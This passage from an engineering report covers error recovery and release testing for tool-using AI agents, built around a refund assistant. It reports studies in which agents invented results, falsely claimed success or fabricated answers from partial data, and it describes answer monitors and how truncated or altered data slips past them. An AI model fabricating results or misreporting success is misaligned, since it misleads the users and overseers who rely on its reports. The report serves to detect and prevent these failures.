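{"error": "timeout", "outcome": "unknown", "next": "check_status"}
```

Four values of `next` would cover most cases: `retry`, `fix_arguments`, `stop` and `check_status`. The last is for payments that may already have gone through.

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, measured how much this kind of advice helps. Without it, five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters retried a call after a temporary error at most 37 percent of the time. They then built software that guesses the type of an error from its wording and adds an instruction to retry, correct the call or stop. On ToolMaze, the benchmark of chained tools, this raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8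 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion.

The software gave the right advice for 29.8 percent of ToolMaze's explicit errors, the wrong advice for 3.9 percent, and none for the rest. A program given the true type of each fault did another 16.8 points better with the small models and 18.5 points better with the large ones. The two programs also placed their advice differently, so the comparison isn't exact, but it supports having the API label its own errors instead of having other software infer their types.

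The advice helped only in some cases. On the 24 multi-step tasks that Kraishan used, it made no measurable difference, perhaps because one better decision seldom changes the final state of a long task. Most of the gain on ToolMaze came from temporary faults, where the right response was to retry. Advice to stop had a clear effect in a small test with a coding agent, in which a data service refused access and the agent had to report the problem. With the advice, the agent reported it in all 12 runs. Without the advice, it reported the problem in 67 percent of runs with one model and 50 percent with the other, and wrote a file of invented results in the other runs.

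The position of the advice in the conversation also mattered. When Woo and colleagues deleted the failed call and added the advice to an earlier message, Llama-3.3-70B stopped after a permanent error in only 2 percent of cases, compared with 95 percent with no intervention. When they kept the failed call and put the same advice in a new message after it, the model stopped every time. A team that rewrites error messages therefore has to test the changes on its own model.

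Advice to retry is dangerous for payments. Woo and colleagues tested only read-only and simulated tools, and they recommend limiting this advice to calls that change nothing or are safe to repeat. For a refund, the code that holds the idempotency key should handle retries and give the model only the final result.

The advice also needs a limit. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), an engineering report, describes replacing a generic "try again" message with specific guidance for six types of error, which substantially improved recovery. But some reminders appeared at every step, and the agent kept responding to them instead of working on the task. The developers now stop after three attempts at the same error.

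### Marking partial data

An agent that receives part of a list may be unable to tell that the list is incomplete. If the reply includes a completeness marker, such as a total count, code can detect missing entries before the model reads it. If the order API reports two past refunds but lists only one, the code discards the list and returns an explicit error. This should reduce fabrication, because Kaynar and colleagues found less than half as much of it when a tool reported data as unavailable as when it returned misleading partial data.

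The count has to come from the database itself. If the API counts the refunds after cutting the list short, the count will match the shortened list, and both will be wrong. A marker also can't show when a complete copy is out of date, so cached records need a timestamp and a maximum age.

Some tools belong to other companies and will never send a marker. For these, *Outcome Monitors* tests a detector that attaches a note, called a receipt, to any suspicious result. According to Woo and colleagues, the receipt names the property the result violates and the tools that could help. On 80 ToolMaze workflows, two DeepSeek models completed 16 and 13 without receipts, and 27 and 26 with them. With a reviewer design adapted from another paper, they completed 19 and 16 at more than five times the cost.

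Even with receipts, about two thirds of the workflows failed. False alarms also add up over a long task. In a later audit, the detector wrongly flagged 1.39 percent of good results. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a task with 50 results is 1 − 0.9861⁵⁰, or about 50 percent. A false alarm that prompts a second lookup does little harm, but one that sends a refund to staff delays an honest customer.

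### A four-stage check of the answer

A monitor is a second model or program that watches an agent and can intervene. Kaynar and colleagues first asked a language model whether each final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones, so they moved most of the check into code:

1. **Grounding.** Code extracts the main values in the answer and rejects it if none of them appears in any tool result.
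2. **Restating.** If the answer contains no value that code can check, the agent has to state its result again, and the code checks the new version.
3. **Recomputing.** If the task asks for a sum, average or count, code calculates it from the rows that the agent retrieved and rejects an answer that doesn't match. This happens before any rejection under stage 1, because a correct total may not appear in any single tool result.
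4. **Drift.** For the remaining answers, a language model judges only whether the agent answered a different question from the one asked.

After a rejection, the agent receives an instruction and can revise its answer once, so a correct run can still succeed after a mistaken rejection. The monitor also covers the earlier steps. Once an error appears, a language model reviews the run after every step and may send the agent up to five corrections.

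| Share of runs with a fault | No monitor | Without stage 4 | All four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabrication | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |
| Fabrication on partial data | 38.3% | 40.7% | 32.1% |

This check misses truncated data for two reasons. The step-by-step review begins only after an error, and a truncated reply doesn't cause one. The monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data. The final check then compares the answer with the same incomplete data. In the earlier example, where the agent reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750, the code would add up the rows the agent had received, also get $32,000, and accept the answer. A completeness marker would give the code something independent of those rows to check against.

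An altered value can also pass stage 1. If the order record wrongly lists the kettle at 84 dollars, an answer that repeats this price passes because 84 appears in a tool result. Stage 1 rejects an answer only when none of its main values appears in a tool result, so an answer with one genuine figure and one invented figure can pass too.

The overall gain can't be credited to the four stages alone, since the monitor also corrected agents during the runs. The monitor used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents, and reviewing the steps took an average of 6.4 model calls per run. The two Llama agents gained most, with correct answers rising from 19 to 39 percent and from 33 to 55 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated 6.9 percentage points less often but also gave 5.7 percentage points fewer correct answers. So a shop with a strong model might benefit less, or even complete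 fewer refunds.

### Choosing a recovery automatically

An orchestrator is the software that runs an agent's steps and passes results between them. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes one that chooses a different response for each kind of failure. It retries after a timeout, repairs invalid arguments, fetches fresh data when a record is stale and consults another source when two results conflict. It then checks the outcome, and stops or hands over the task after a fixed number of attempts.

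| Test | Retry only | Start the plan again | Self-healing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 synthetic tasks, six fault levels | 94.5% | 93.8% | 98.8% |
| The same tasks at two fault levels, one recovery attempt allowed | 85.3% | 88.2% | 94.0% |
| Live model, 30 runs per method | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The second row is the most useful because it shows that the gain didn't come simply from trying more often. Removing the step that diagnoses the failure also lowered success, from 99.3 to 95.7 percent. But the first two rows come from a deterministic program with simulated tools, not from a language model, and Babu and Agrawal wrote both the faults and the recovery rules. In both comparisons with a live model, every method completed every task, so the design's advantage with real agents is still unproven.

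The result for quiet faults should be read with similar caution. Orchestrators without a verifier returned wrong but plausible answers in 13.2 to 17.6 percent of cases, and the one with a verifier returned none. That verifier used the success criteria written for each task, which gave it something close to an answer key. The refund assistant has no such key for checking a customer's claim. With a live model, switching on the verifier raised success from 96.7 to 100 percent, but each group had only 30 runs, so the difference is a single run.

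A table of responses in code is still a sensible design because it is easy to read and test, but for payments it needs a different entry for timeouts. Babu and Agrawal themselves call for more conservative recovery when a tool's effects are irreversible, including idempotency checks and possibly human confirmation.

### Training and prompts

In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained models to recover from tool failures. They inserted errors into recorded runs and had GPT-5 write suitable recoveries, which gave them more than 50,000 examples. When the trained agent encounters an error, it also looks up the most similar case in a collection of more than 55 failures and follows the recovery stored there.

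The best-known result is for the model Gemma-3-12B, whose recovery rate rose from 23.75 percent without training to 89.86 percent according to the abstract, or 89.68 percent according to the results table. Without the lookup, the trained model recovered from 61.4 percent of failures, so training accounts for only part of the gain.

The model falsely claimed success after about 17 percent of failures, down from 71 percent. That rate would still be far too high for an assistant that reports payments. The average number of steps to recover also rose, from about 2.1 to 3.2.

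GPT-5 wrote the training examples, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the scores may partly reflect how closely a model imitates the kind of recovery GPT-5 writes and rates highly. The evidence on unfamiliar errors is also unclear, because the strong results Vuddanti and colleagues report for them are almost identical to the figures in the main table. Their recovery guide recommends retrying timeouts, which could cause duplicate refunds if the refund API doesn't protect against repeated requests.

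Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy to try. Kaynar and colleagues added a short instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3 to 13.7 percent, and the rate of correct answers hardly changed. The instruction worked best when the agent could see that something had failed, as when the operating system denied access and fabrication fell from 15 to 6 percent. On partial data, fabrication went from 38 to 40 percent, presumably because an agent that believes its data is complete sees no conflict with the instruction.

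Asking models to check more didn't solve this either. Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. The detection rate for wrong values was 60.6 percent without the instruction and 59.6 percent with it. Sun and colleagues had found that a short warning helped models spot errors, but their models judged one result at a time, while Kraishan's had to notice the error in the middle of a task. A better prompt might still work, since Kraishan tested only one sentence on one model family, but a team shouldn't count such a sentence as a repair until its own tests show an effect.

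### Replaying the identical fault

A run that succeeds after a repair may have succeeded by luck, or because the fault occurred at a different point. *AgentCheck* reduces this uncertainty by repeating the same fault:

1. Run the agent with its real tools, and store every reply under the tool's name, its arguments and the number of the call.
2. Run the task again from the stored replies, but alter one of them.
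3. Record which checks fail, such as a rule against inventing a value after a timeout.
4. Apply a possible fix.
5. Run the task again with the same alteration at the same call, and see whether the failed checks now pass.

With ten scenarios for each of the 12 fault types, the best agent, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, passed 105 of 120, and the weakest, using Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, passed 77. The weakest agent then repeated the scenarios with several fixes:

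| Fault | No fix | Retry | All fixes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Permission denied | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Empty result | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Stale value | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Contradictory results | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Answer to a different question | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Retrying helped with faults that produced a visible error but not with wrong data. Its success with denied permission is suspicious, though, because a real denial doesn't normally disappear on a second attempt. The injected denial probably affected only one call. A tester should repeat the test with a denial that affects every call before accepting a retry as the repair.

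Fixes can interfere with each other. The agent passed all ten timeout scenarios with retrying alone, but only six with the full set of fixes. Small differences mean little, however, because results also varied between runs without any fix. The agent passed three scenarios involving an answer to a different question in this comparison, but only one in the main comparison.

*AgentCheck* reports a fix as confirmed if every check that failed before now passes, so a fix could break a check that had passed earlier and still count as confirmed. The tester should therefore rerun all the checks, along with the clean run.

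Replay has another limit once the agent leaves the recorded path. Suppose the original run read only the order record, but the repaired assistant also reads the payment history. That call has no stored reply, so it goes to the live tool. The two runs may then use data from different days, and a new call could change something real. The paper recommends using live mode only with read-only or sandboxed tools.

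Stored replies are also unsuitable for testing duplicate payments. If the assistant repeats a refund request and receives a stored "paid", no second payment appears in any ledger. These tests need the fake refund API and a freshly restored test database, so the assistant can make different requests while starting from the same data.

### A release rule for the refund assistant

Every repaired defect should become a permanent test. The test stores the order, the starting database, the fault, the event that triggers the fault and the safe outcome. The tester first runs it on the unrepaired version to confirm that it detects the defect. Some variants, such as a list cut at a different place, should stay hidden from the programmers so that the repair doesn't fit only the known example.

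The shop then sets its limits before it sees the results. One possible rule is:

| Requirement | Test | Needed for release |
|---|---|---|
| Correct payments | Each fault that can affect a payment, on 300 different orders | No wrong, duplicate or unscreened payment |
| Working repairs | The same fault with the repair switched off | The test detects the old defect |
| Limited authority | Forbidden requests under every forced fallback | The system refuses all of them |
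| True messages | Quiet faults on 300 different orders | At most 5 misleading messages |
| Useful service | 300 clean runs on different orders | At least 285 correct refunds |

The rule for payments is strict. If eight faults can affect a payment and each causes a wrong one in 0.1 percent of runs, the chance of at least one wrong payment in the 2,400 runs is 1 − 0.999²⁴⁰⁰, or about 91 percent, so the release would very likely fail. This strictness is reasonable because code should make wrong payments impossible, so even one points to a defect that somebody can find.

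Messages depend on the model, so a limit of zero misleading messages would be unrealistic. Five in 300 runs would mean the true rate is probably below about 3.5 percent. The last requirement prevents the shop from passing the other tests by refusing every refund.

A pass applies only to the system that the shop tested. Woo and colleagues ran Llama-3.3-70B on ToolMaze tasks with no fault, and the pass rate was 82 percent with their own serving software but only 24 percent with llama.cpp, another program for running models. Differences in how the programs compress the model and format its input may explain part of the gap. Whatever the cause, a shop's change of provider can alter behaviour even when the model's name stays the same.

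| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model, model version or reasoning setting | The whole suite, including clean runs |
| Prompt or tool description | Clean runs, quiet faults and honest reporting of failures |
| Schema or API version | Parsing, units, renamed fields, partial data and duplicate payments |
| Provider, gateway or serving software | Tool-call format, refusals, guardrails, fallbacks and clean runs |
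| Guardrail or credential | Failed checks and forbidden requests |

Providers can also change a service without telling their customers, so the shop should run a small part of the suite every day and the whole suite if those results shift. One new failure on a model-dependent test may be ordinary variation, so the shop should compare it with repeated clean runs. The shop should stop the release at once if it finds a wrong payment, without waiting for that comparison.

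If a new version fails the rule, the shop can still release it with fewer permissions. The assistant could collect the complaint, look up the order and prepare the refund, while a member of staff checks the payment history and issues the payment. The assistant's login would not need the permission to move money until the repaired version passes.
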